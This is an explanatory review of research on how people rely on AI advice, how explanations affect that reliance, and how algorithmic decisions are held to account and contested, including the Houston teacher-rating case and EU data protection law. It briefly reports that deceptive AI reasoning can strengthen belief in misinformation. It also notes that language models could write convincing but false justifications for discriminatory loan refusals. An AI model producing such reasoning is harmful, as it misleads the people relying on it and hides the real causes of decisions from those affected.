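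How much people say they rely on an AI system is also a poor guide to how often they follow its recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between the two, so people's answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Reported reliance was higher among people who made more use of the system's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence. The evidence may have exposed the system's mistakes, or people who already doubted the system may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

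### Two much-cited experiments

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave an answer, saw a model's answer and could then change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the model would be right on half of them, and anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%. In the group that saw only its answers, accuracy fell slightly with the model's help, from 55.5% to 53.9%. Buijsman presents this as people wasting advice that was 86% accurate, but 86% was the model's accuracy on reviews in general.

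The experiment shows that this group could hardly tell good advice from bad. They kept their own answer 72% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong, and 70% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right.

A second group also saw highlights, generated with the LIME method, on the words that had most influenced the model. These people kept their right answers 69% of the time and their wrong ones 61% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. Following the model more often couldn't have produced this gain, because the model was right only half the time. The highlights therefore seem to have helped people judge the advice, but only a little, and their accuracy with the model was not significantly better than their accuracy alone. Their reported trust was almost the same as the first group's, so a survey of trust would not have shown the improvement.

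The other experiment, in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), is about effort. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to pick candidates for a job that required mathematical ability. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications, based on real people whose scores on an international maths test Dell'Acqua already had. Some worked alone, while others had help from a system that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters did worse with the 85% system than with the 75% one.

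Ethan Mollick goes further in a popular book, saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates accuracy rates from Dell'Acqua's tables that don't support this claim. Recruiters were right about 72% of the time alone, 75% with the 75%-accurate system and 74% with the 85%-accurate system. The one-point gap between the last two could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger on a score that accounted for recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was borderline.

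The evidence that better advice reduced effort is stronger. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, who spent about as long as recruiters working alone. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". But as Collins points out, a recruiter who had let the 85% system make every decision would have beaten the others in that group by more than ten percentage points. They must have rejected good recommendations much more often than they corrected bad ones, so under-reliance hurt their results more than over-reliance did.

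None of the recruiters saw explanations, so the experiment can't tell us whether explanations would have helped them choose which recommendations to reject.

### More agreement, but not better judgement

Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier experiments in which people saw which features had mattered to a particular decision. These explanations improved people's reliance in two experiments, made it worse in two and had no effect in the fifth. One of the two experiments that found an improvement also tested counterfactuals and examples, which made no difference. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of this kind of research, concludes that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system together outperform the better of the two alone.

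Buijsman doesn't think these failures show that understanding a system is useless. In several studies, people who had seen explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do in new cases, so they may not have understood it.

Explanations may also just make people agree with a system more often. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people who saw only which features mattered. But they were less likely than people who saw no explanation to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

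Extra agreement can look like better judgement if the adviser is usually right. Suppose an adviser is right in a share *a* of cases, and explanations make people follow an extra share *d* of its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Appropriate reliance then changes by

*ad* − (1 − *a*)*d* = (2*a* − 1)*d*

If an AI adviser is right 80% of the time, people who follow an extra 5% of its advice raise their appropriate reliance by three percentage points, even though they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

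Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. There was no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. An institution that wants its staff to catch mistakes should therefore measure how often they reject wrong advice, as well as how often they reach the right answer.

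### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people often over-rely on AI advice because checking it is too much work. In earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if someone has to read a passage to answer a question about it, a paragraph defending the AI's answer doesn't save them much time.

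They tested this with mazes. People had to work out which of four exits was the real one, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the suggested route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

Drawing the route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but worked no better than having no explanation. In a version where the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants followed a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, people over-relied less when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

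A simple calculation shows how these results fit together. Let *B* be the value of a right answer to the user, *a* the share of advice that is right, *s* the cost of solving the problem alone and *v* the cost of checking the advice. Assume that a check always exposes wrong advice, and that the user then solves the problem herself. Her expected gains are:

- follow the advice: *aB*
- solve the problem alone: *B* − *s*
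- check the advice: *B* − *v* − (1 − *a*)*s*

Suppose a right answer is worth £60 to her and the adviser is right 80% of the time, except where the table gives other figures. An easy problem costs £5 of effort to solve and a hard one £20. A quick check costs £3 and a slow one £10.

| Situation | Follow | Solve alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, quick check | £48 | £55 | £56 |
| Hard problem, quick check | £48 | £40 | £53 |
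| Hard problem, slow check | £48 | £40 | £46 |
| Hard problem, slow check, answer worth £100 | £80 | £80 | £86 |
| Hard problem, quick check, adviser right 98% of the time | £58.80 | £40 | £56.60 |

If a problem is easy, she is better off solving it herself, so she wouldn't follow the advice blindly even without an explanation. If it is hard, she would follow the advice blindly unless an explanation gave her a quick way to check it. A slow check, like the written directions, is worth the effort only when more is at stake.

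The last row is close to Dell'Acqua's theory of why people stop paying attention. In his model, a recruiter investigates a candidate only if the AI is likely enough to be wrong to justify the effort. As the AI improves, the recruiter investigates less often. A user who stops checking a very accurate adviser may therefore be acting sensibly, at least if she is the only one harmed by the remaining mistakes.

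An explanation reduces over-reliance on AI when it makes checking an answer easier than solving the problem alone, and people have enough reason to check. Showing people which features mattered often fails because it doesn't help them check the answer. A recruiter who learns that a system gave weight to a candidate's statistics course still doesn't know whether the candidate is good at maths.

Leaving the user some work may also help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by Sander de Jong and colleagues, reports two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. They can't have done so only by making suggestions easier to check, since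 a partial explanation presumably takes more effort to use than a full one. De Jong and colleagues intended the gaps to make people think about the suggestion instead of simply accepting it.

### Language models that advise professionals

Maze solutions are unusually easy to check, because a route either crosses a wall or doesn't. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic task with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Their clients often need help with the rules for food stamps, which depend on details such as age, disability and types of income. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong.

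| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbots helped caseworkers a lot, but the benefit levelled off once the chatbots were right about 80% of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers with the best chatbots could have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion. On hard questions, where the control group scored 22%, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%.

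The caseworkers also over-relied on the chatbot. On the questions that the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so many caseworkers must have given up answers they would have got right by themselves. Encouraging them to trust the chatbot more would have reduced under-reliance but made over-reliance worse.

The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to use other tools, such as Google, so the caseworkers had no easy way to check a suggestion. In an office, a chatbot could quote the rule that supports its answer, and a caseworker could read that rule faster than she could find it in a manual. This would help even if the rule hadn't influenced the chatbot's answer.

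Checking is harder when the adviser produces a long, plausible argument. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 758 management consultants worked on business tasks, some of them with GPT-4. GPT-4 improved individual performance by 40% on a creative task that suited it. On a problem where it missed contextual information, consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those who worked without it. Users who had a short training session on GPT-4 did 29% worse, compared with 16% for users without training. Buijsman suspects that the consultants copied the model's answers with less thought of their own.

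*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations that sound plausible, without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have found that deceptive AI reasoning can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. One response, which *Adjust for Trust* tests, is to show explanations only when a user's trust is low. The idea is that a sceptical reader will examine an explanation more critically, and may stop rejecting correct advice. But a designer who does this has to know when the user's trust is too low, which depends on whether the advice is correct.

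### When people can't check, or don't

For many decisions about people, an explanation doesn't let the user check whether the AI's advice is correct. If a credit model's explanation shows that two missed payments counted against an applicant, the loan officer can check whether the payments were missed, but not whether the applicant would default, because that hasn't happened yet.

Schemmer and colleagues draw a related distinction between systematic and random errors. If a model often misjudges people who are paid in cash, an experienced officer might learn to overrule it in those cases. But if its mistakes follow no pattern that anyone can recognise, no explanation will help her pick out the bad advice.

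People also skip checks that take almost no effort. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* describes an experiment in which roughly 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four clicked on any link. Most of the others may have seen no reason to doubt what they read, and they had much less reason to check than a lawyer citing a case to a court, because an error would have had little consequence for them.

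People may also look less closely at an AI system's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion, according to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). A manager who already suspects that an applicant is unreliable could accept a poor argument for rejecting him but notice the flaw in an equally poor argument for hiring him. The paper also points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. When they don't, researchers can't tell which box of the table a person's response belongs in.

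The calculation above uses the value of a right answer to the person doing the checking, who may have much less to lose than the person the decision is about. An applicant could lose her home because of a wrong refusal while the loan officer loses nothing, and every check slows the officer down. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that users may still defer to a system if its explanations are too cumbersome to verify in real time. A bank that wants its officers to check has to give them time to do it and a reason to care about mistaken refusals as well as defaults.

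Raising the stakes doesn't always work, though. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested three kinds of pressure on people spotting fake hotel reviews: a bonus for right answers, a deduction for wrong ones, and a bonus with a time limit. Pressure could improve or worsen people's use of the advice, depending on the conditions. Trying harder is less useful when people don't know what to look for, and the larger reward in the maze experiments may have worked partly because tracing a route more carefully was sure to expose a mistake.

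Designers can also push people to think, for instance by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people and found that they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that these designs also made people less likely to follow correct advice. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its software by customer satisfaction would tend to reject them. The designs most helped people who enjoy difficult thinking.

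### When a good adviser gets worse

Most of these experiments last a single session. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) makes this point about methods that prompt people to think. At work, people may use the same adviser for years, and its accuracy may change.

Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, an answer, or both. Buijsman, who describes the instructions as explanations, reports that when people solved reasoning puzzles, those who received only answers relied on the chatbot more. They relied on it just as much after its accuracy dropped, and the people who had relied on it most did worst. Explanations seemed to reduce this risk. If they worked by teaching people how to solve the puzzles, this is evidence for maintaining users' own skills,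 but it doesn't show that explaining how the chatbot reached its answer would have the same effect.

Suppose an AI adviser's accuracy drops from 95% to 70%. The accuracy of someone who accepts all its advice drops by the same amount, while that of someone who catches and corrects four out of five of its mistakes drops only from 99% to 94%. Checking the advice added four percentage points while the adviser was good, so a manager might well have thought it a waste of time, but it adds 24 points after the drop.

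The AI Frontiers article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, written by researchers who published a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, argues that average gains can mask rare but severe failures in fields such as aviation, health care and nuclear energy. Suppose a hospital's new warning system prevents a hundred minor errors a year, but nurses who depend on it miss a cardiac arrest that it failed to flag. The hospital's overall error rate would still have fallen.

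## Who answers for a decision and how it can be contested

If nurses miss a cardiac arrest because a warning system failed to flag it, the patient's family will want someone to answer for it. The hospital could blame the nurses, and the nurses could blame the software. The company that sold the software may have told staff in the manual to keep watching their patients.

We can split accountability, in Bovens's sense, into five parts. The table applies them to the lender whose neural network refused a loan.

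| Part | At the lender | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The lender, which chose the network | A law or contract that names it |
| To whom | A court, a regulator or an appeals panel | The power to demand evidence |
| For what | One refusal, or the use of the network | Records and tests, and sometimes an explanation |
| By what standard | Correct data, equal treatment, an acceptable error rate | Published criteria |
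| With what consequence | A reversal, compensation or a fine | A person with authority to impose it |

Only the third part requires an explanation of the network, and many complaints don't require one. A record of the income figure the lender used can reveal a wrong entry, and rerunning the application with the applicant's sex and first name changed can show whether her sex counted against her. She needs an explanation if the lender had its facts right but she thinks the network weighed them badly. The developers may also need one to keep the mistake from happening again.

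An explanation is not enough to contest a decision. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) separates why an institution made a decision from whether the decision was correct. Someone who has an explanation may still have no evidence to check it against and no forum to hear her case. Even if there is one, it may have no clear standard to apply or no power to correct the mistake. A credit bureau, for example, might admit that a record is wrong but never update it.

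Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. People who had obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of their 109 finished cases, while people with none won one of 11. As Stewart acknowledges, this doesn't show that evidence wins cases, because the disputes that reach a court are not typical. Stewart also coded every case alone, and in borderline cases counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Plaintiffs who can do that probably have a better case anyway. Six of the eight who lost despite having evidence were suing online platforms, which Section 230, a US law, protects from liability.

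The evidence used to contest AI decisions doesn't have to explain any particular decision. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup. The commission had compared the results of many applications and found that the company's hiring software screened out people over 55.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". The argument goes roughly like this:

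1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee what it will do.
2. Nobody can fully control or foresee what a learning machine will do.
3. The machine can't be responsible for itself.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the things it does.

As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes this view, society must either ban such machines or accept the gap. The problem gets worse when several people are involved. A loan officer may be able to stop a refusal without understanding the score behind it, while the engineers who understand the network never see the application. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites Fraser and Suzor's argument that accountability makes sense only if the same party has both knowledge and control at the same time.

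Even when a machine makes the decision, someone chose to use the machine. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats this choice as the first and most important judgement anyone makes about an opaque system. The default should be not to deploy one unless it clearly improves results or saves work. A lender that deploys one can't foresee which applicants its network will misjudge, but it can foresee that the network will misjudge some. If the network is wrong 5% of the time, the lender should expect about 500 wrong decisions in every 10,000.

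The first premise therefore looks too strong. A delivery company can't foresee which of its vans will crash, but we still expect it to compensate the people they hit. Similarly, a lender that knowingly accepts a 5% error rate can owe a review and a correction to the people it wrongly refuses.

This reply doesn't show that someone is always to blame. Suppose the lender tested several systems, chose the one with the fewest errors and monitored it carefully. It may have done nothing wrong, and punishing it for a single bad refusal would be unfair. That leaves what John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. The gap matters more after a death than after a refused loan, because the loan applicant mainly needs the lender to reconsider.

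*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the debate between fatalists, who think nobody can close the responsibility gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it. Others look for new forms of responsibility, such as a duty to put things right in future. Buijsman notes that philosophers disagree about whether responsibility is ever really missing, but he thinks opacity clearly makes it harder to account for a mistake afterwards. For example, a lender can accept full responsibility for wrongly refusing a loan and still be unable to explain the mistake.

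### When the evidence is somewhere else

Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that a decision often comes from a chain of models, data sources, software services and human interventions that different organisations control. A lender, for example, might buy its scores from an agency that runs a third company's model. The lender has the legal duty to explain a refusal, but it may have only the score, while another company has the information it needs.

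Companies often record what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, prompt, settings or cut-off. Suppliers also update their models, so a system may not behave as it did when it was tested. If an applicant refused in March complains in September, the lender might run her application again and get an approval. Without a record of how the system was set up in March, the lender can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake or the model has changed since.

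Better records would solve much of this, even if the model remained just as hard to understand. For each decision, the lender could keep the data it used, the exact version and settings of the model, the score, the cut-off and any change staff made. If the supplier also kept the old version of the model, an auditor could rerun the decision with one fact changed. The same records from thousands of applicants would show whether the lender treated similar people differently. But the lender has to secure its right to this material when it signs the contract, because a supplier has little reason to hand it over once there is a dispute.

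### The Houston teachers

The Houston Independent School District, in Texas, had not secured that right. From 2011 it rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. The system compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it was:

index = teacher's score ÷ standard error

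An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. If a teacher's score was −3, a standard error of 1.51 would give her an index of −1.99, while a standard error of 1.49 would give her −2.01 and put her in the lowest category. The teachers' expert told the court there was no meaningful difference between those two figures.

In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the next few years it removed between a fifth and a quarter of them each year. The Houston Federation of Teachers and individual teachers sued in 2014.

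According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. It gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of their students, but accepted that they could never reproduce their own scores from this. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores either, despite having much more access to the code.

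The district also admitted that mistakes could happen, but it would not promptly correct one. Changing the information for one teacher would mean paying for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change every other teacher's score. The court added that if each score depended on all the others, a teacher could not verify hers without the data behind everyone else's.

The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who were dismissed after positive drug tests. The laboratory samples no longer existed, so the men could not have them retested, and an appeal court overturned their dismissals. The Houston court agreed that teachers similarly needed a chance to test their scores. It said that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", and it didn't order SAS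 to reveal its secrets. Choosing a supplier that refused to help did not release the district from its duty.

The court allowed the teachers' claim about fair procedure to go to trial but ruled for the district on all their other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. It held that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

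The parties settled the case later in 2017. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to set up a panel to discuss teacher appraisal and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district had been able to see how SAS calculated the scores.

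The court agreed that the teachers must be able to check the calculation, but treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question. If SAS had released everything and the calculations had been correct, the district might have been free to keep dismissing teachers. In disputes over machine learning, the software has usually calculated correctly, so people need another way to show that a decision was wrong.

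### What shows that a decision is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. Suppose a lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. If it refuses an applicant, it could be wrong because she would have repaid, or because the facts in her application imply a 95% chance and the model estimated 85%. She can't prove in advance that she will repay, so she usually has to challenge the estimate or the facts behind it.

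Standard explanations give little help to someone contesting a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately overfitted a model to a well-known German credit dataset. The model refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money should help, so the model has probably made a mistake. But the mistake may be in approving the larger loan. If the applicant was too risky for either loan, the refusal was correct.

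They prove a similar result for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts that is enough to determine the model's answer. If an explanation conflicts with a sound common-sense rule, this shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. Most models make such errors, so the conflict is weak evidence that her own refusal was wrong.

She would do better to show that the lender had a fact wrong. The applicant in Dublin whose file included someone else's missed payment could show that her true score was 5, which was enough for a loan. With a more complicated model, she couldn't work out her corrected score by hand. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore let people see their data and try a limited number of alternative inputs. Stewart suggests something similar, and so does *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and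 Grote, 2026). Huang and Grote point out that the burden of proof usually falls on the decision-subject when she contests a decision, whereas developers and institutions have to show that the system as a whole is reliable. Trying alternative inputs makes her burden lighter, and limiting their number makes the model harder to copy.

A person contesting a decision might also have evidence that the model never considered. For example, software may flag a student's essay as the work of a chatbot even though she has handwritten notes and a dozen earlier drafts. If the software's developers built it to read only the final text, she needs to take this evidence to a person who can clear her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but the proof assumes that the decision-maker weighs the evidence perfectly, which a tired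 teacher may not do.

### When equally good models disagree

Predictive multiplicity, the least familiar kind of evidence, means that equally accurate models disagree about the same person. Suppose two models each classify 95% of 10,000 applicants correctly, so each makes 500 mistakes. If those mistakes are about different people, the models disagree about 1,000 applicants, and the lender can't tell from their accuracy scores which model is right about any of them.

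Developers make some choices for good reasons and others arbitrarily, such as the random numbers that start the training. If they repeated the process with different arbitrary choices, they would get a different model that they would have been just as willing to use. Suppose a lender trains 100 models like this, and 65 of them refuse a particular applicant while 35 approve her. Given her facts, either approval or refusal is correct. If approval is correct, 65 of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 35 are. So whichever it is, at least 35% of them are wrong. In general,

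P(a model made this way is wrong about her) ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

This assumes that the lender's data about her are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The models also have to be a random sample. Otherwise, the lender could train thousands and show her only the ones that refused her.

Freiesleben and colleagues think such disagreement can make a decision indefensible, but it doesn't seem to be enough reason to reverse one. The smaller share can never be more than half, so the bound can't show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right, and with 65 models against her, refusal may still be the better guess. The disagreement is nevertheless a strong reason to look at her application again, because few people would accept a refusal if they knew that a different random number might well have got them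 the loan.

The lender's next step should depend on how far apart the models' estimates are. If they all put the applicant's chance of repaying between 88% and 92%, she is a borderline case by every estimate, and the lender loses little by approving her. If some estimates are 60% and others 98%, the lender knows very little about her and should ask for more information.

If all 100 models learned from the same biased records, they could all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a refusal was right. Freiesleben and colleagues don't address this kind of ethical challenge. They also admit that their proposals might expose trade secrets and could be expensive, since a lender would have to train many models and respond to new evidence. But they argue that the right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and that an institution that can't provide it should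 perhaps not automate the decision.

### Reasons written afterwards

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, wants lenders to provide "justifiable AI", meaning they would give customers an argument for a decision rather than a description of how a model produced it. Technical explanations mostly help developers. When researchers showed such explanations to lawyers, the lawyers found them alien and hard to use.

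The idea depends on a distinction that philosophers of science make between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A chemist may think of a theory in a dream but must defend it with experiments. Similarly, a judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, however she first arrived at her view. Górski adds that a Polish court can consult an expert witness but can't justify its judgment just by saying that the expert decided the matter. Likewise, a bank that buys a credit score should have to do more than cite the score when it justifies a decision.

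In practice, a bank would tell the applicant what kinds of data it used, why they were relevant, and how they led to a refusal under its rules and the law. She can then dispute these claims. If the bank says her debts are too high for her income, she can show that she has paid one off.

The objection is that these reasons may have nothing to do with the real cause. Suppose the network gave her a low score because of her postcode. A member of staff looks through her file, sees that her debts are 45% of her income and writes that this is too high. The figure is true and would be a respectable reason to refuse a loan. Górski suggests that language models could write such letters, and calls the likely results "seemingly convincing". A bank could then produce a respectable reason for every refusal, including the discriminatory ones, at almost no cost.

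An auditor could test whether the stated reason matters by looking at other applicants whose debts were about 45% of their income. If the bank approved 700 out of 1,000 of them, high debt can't be the whole explanation. The auditor could also change the applicant's postcode and run the network again to see whether the decision changes. The applicant could test the reason by disproving it. If she shows that her debts are really 20% of her income and the bank just looks for another reason to refuse her, its first letter didn't give the real reason.

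Górski's comparison with judges is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. A judge normally writes her own reasons, and she can change her mind if she finds that she can't defend the result she intended. Someone whose only job is to defend the network's decisions can't do this. Written reasons are a real check only if the person writing them can reverse a decision instead of defending it, and a person with that power is close to making the decision herself.

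### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman argues that people need to be able to explain the final decision, which may be possible even when an opaque system helped with it. He suggests arranging the work so that they can, mainly by avoiding systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision, since these leave a person only to accept or reject it.

One of his examples is a system for diagnosing sepsis. The system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them, instead of predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor orders the tests and interprets the results. If the patient asks why she is getting antibiotics, the doctor can point to the results without mentioning the AI.

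In another, a health insurer uses AI to screen claims. It automatically pays any claim with a high enough score, and staff regularly check a sample. Nobody needs to contest these payments. An employee examines each remaining claim without help from the AI, having been told only that the case is complicated. The employees end up paying many of these claims, and whoever rejects one can give the reasons.

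The Swedish breast screening study also fits this pattern. A radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, so the AI's answer couldn't influence the radiologist's. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman went for further tests, and the diagnosis depended on those tests.

In all three cases, the AI still affects the outcome in ways that a person may be unable to explain. A doctor can explain the results of the tests she ordered, but she may not know why the system never suggested a test that would have found the illness. Buijsman assumes that doctors will stay skilled enough to judge which tests they need. The insurer's customers may want to know why they waited a month when others were paid in a minute. If the software sent 40% of claims from one district to staff and 10% from another, the delay would itself be a decision that somebody should answer for.

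The arrangement scales well when most decisions are favourable. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a week and the software pays 8,000 of them. If each of the other 2,000 takes half an hour, 25 full-time staff can handle them. But an employer with 10,000 applicants for 100 jobs can't accept everyone with a high score. It has to reject 9,900 people, and reading their applications for half an hour each would take one person more than two years.

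Having staff decide claims so that a person can explain every rejection may also make the decisions less accurate. If staff wrongly reject 6% of the 2,000 claims they examine each week, and the software would have wrongly rejected only 2%, then 80 more people lose money they were owed. This gap will grow if AI systems keep improving and people don't.

The employer could instead let the software reject applicants and have a person reconsider anyone who asks. If one in ten asked, the reviews would take about 500 hours, which a large company could manage. But applicants who don't know the software made a mistake have little reason to ask. When someone does ask, the reviewer would need to read the application without seeing the score, and have the authority to offer an interview before someone else gets the job.

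## What the law entitles people to know

In the European Union, an employer would need a legal basis to let software reject 9,900 job applicants. EU law prohibits most important decisions that software makes alone, including automatic rejection of job applicants. The law allows an exception for decisions that are necessary to enter into a contract. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 suggest this exception can cover an employer with tens of thousands of applications to sift. Even then, a rejected applicant can ask for a person to intervene, and a court ruling in 2025 confirmed that she can also ask for an explanation.

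The table compares the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with four other laws. None of them requires an institution to justify its rules, which Vredenburgh's moral argument would require.

| Law | Covers decisions a person makes with a system's help | How the system works | Reasons for one decision | Review by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Only its role in the decision | Main elements | No |
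| US credit law | Yes | No | Main reasons | No |
| California's privacy rules | Rarely | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Yes | Only the kinds of data and decisions | No | No |

### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. The person can then give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

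Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people certain things when obtaining their data, and Article 15 lets people ask for the same things later. For automated decisions, these include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but recitals don't create rights by themselves.

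In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would have to show at least how the facts a model uses relate to its predictions. A lender that couldn't show this for its neural network might have to change its model.

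Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that people would have only a right to be informed. Article 22 lists the safeguards that organisations must provide, and an explanation isn't one of them. The European Parliament had proposed including one, so legislators seem to have left it out deliberately. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide information before there is any decision to explain, so that information can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and her co-authors thought the words should have the same meaning there.

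That last step was the weakest, because an applicant can use Article 15 after the lender refuses her. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in 2017 that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) later took a similar view, but it first had to rule on which decisions Article 22 covers.

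### When a score is a decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

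The CJEU rejected this last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 applies to the agency. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

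The CJEU was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to share the information it held, and the bank, which might have that duty, usually wouldn't have the information. Piernot describes the same problem in decisions that pass through several companies.

The court also settled a long-standing question by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition, not just a right that people have to claim. A company that makes such decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions breaks the law even if nobody complains. When a company relies on a national law that permits automated decisions, that law must still let people ask for human intervention.

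The ruling doesn't specify how closely a lender has to follow the scores. A bank that refuses 970 out of every 1,000 people with low scores is probably letting the score settle the decision, while a bank whose staff read every file and refuse 600 probably isn't. A lender can therefore avoid Article 22 by giving its loan officers a real say. A person would then judge each application from the start, but applicants might lose the right to learn how the system produced the score.

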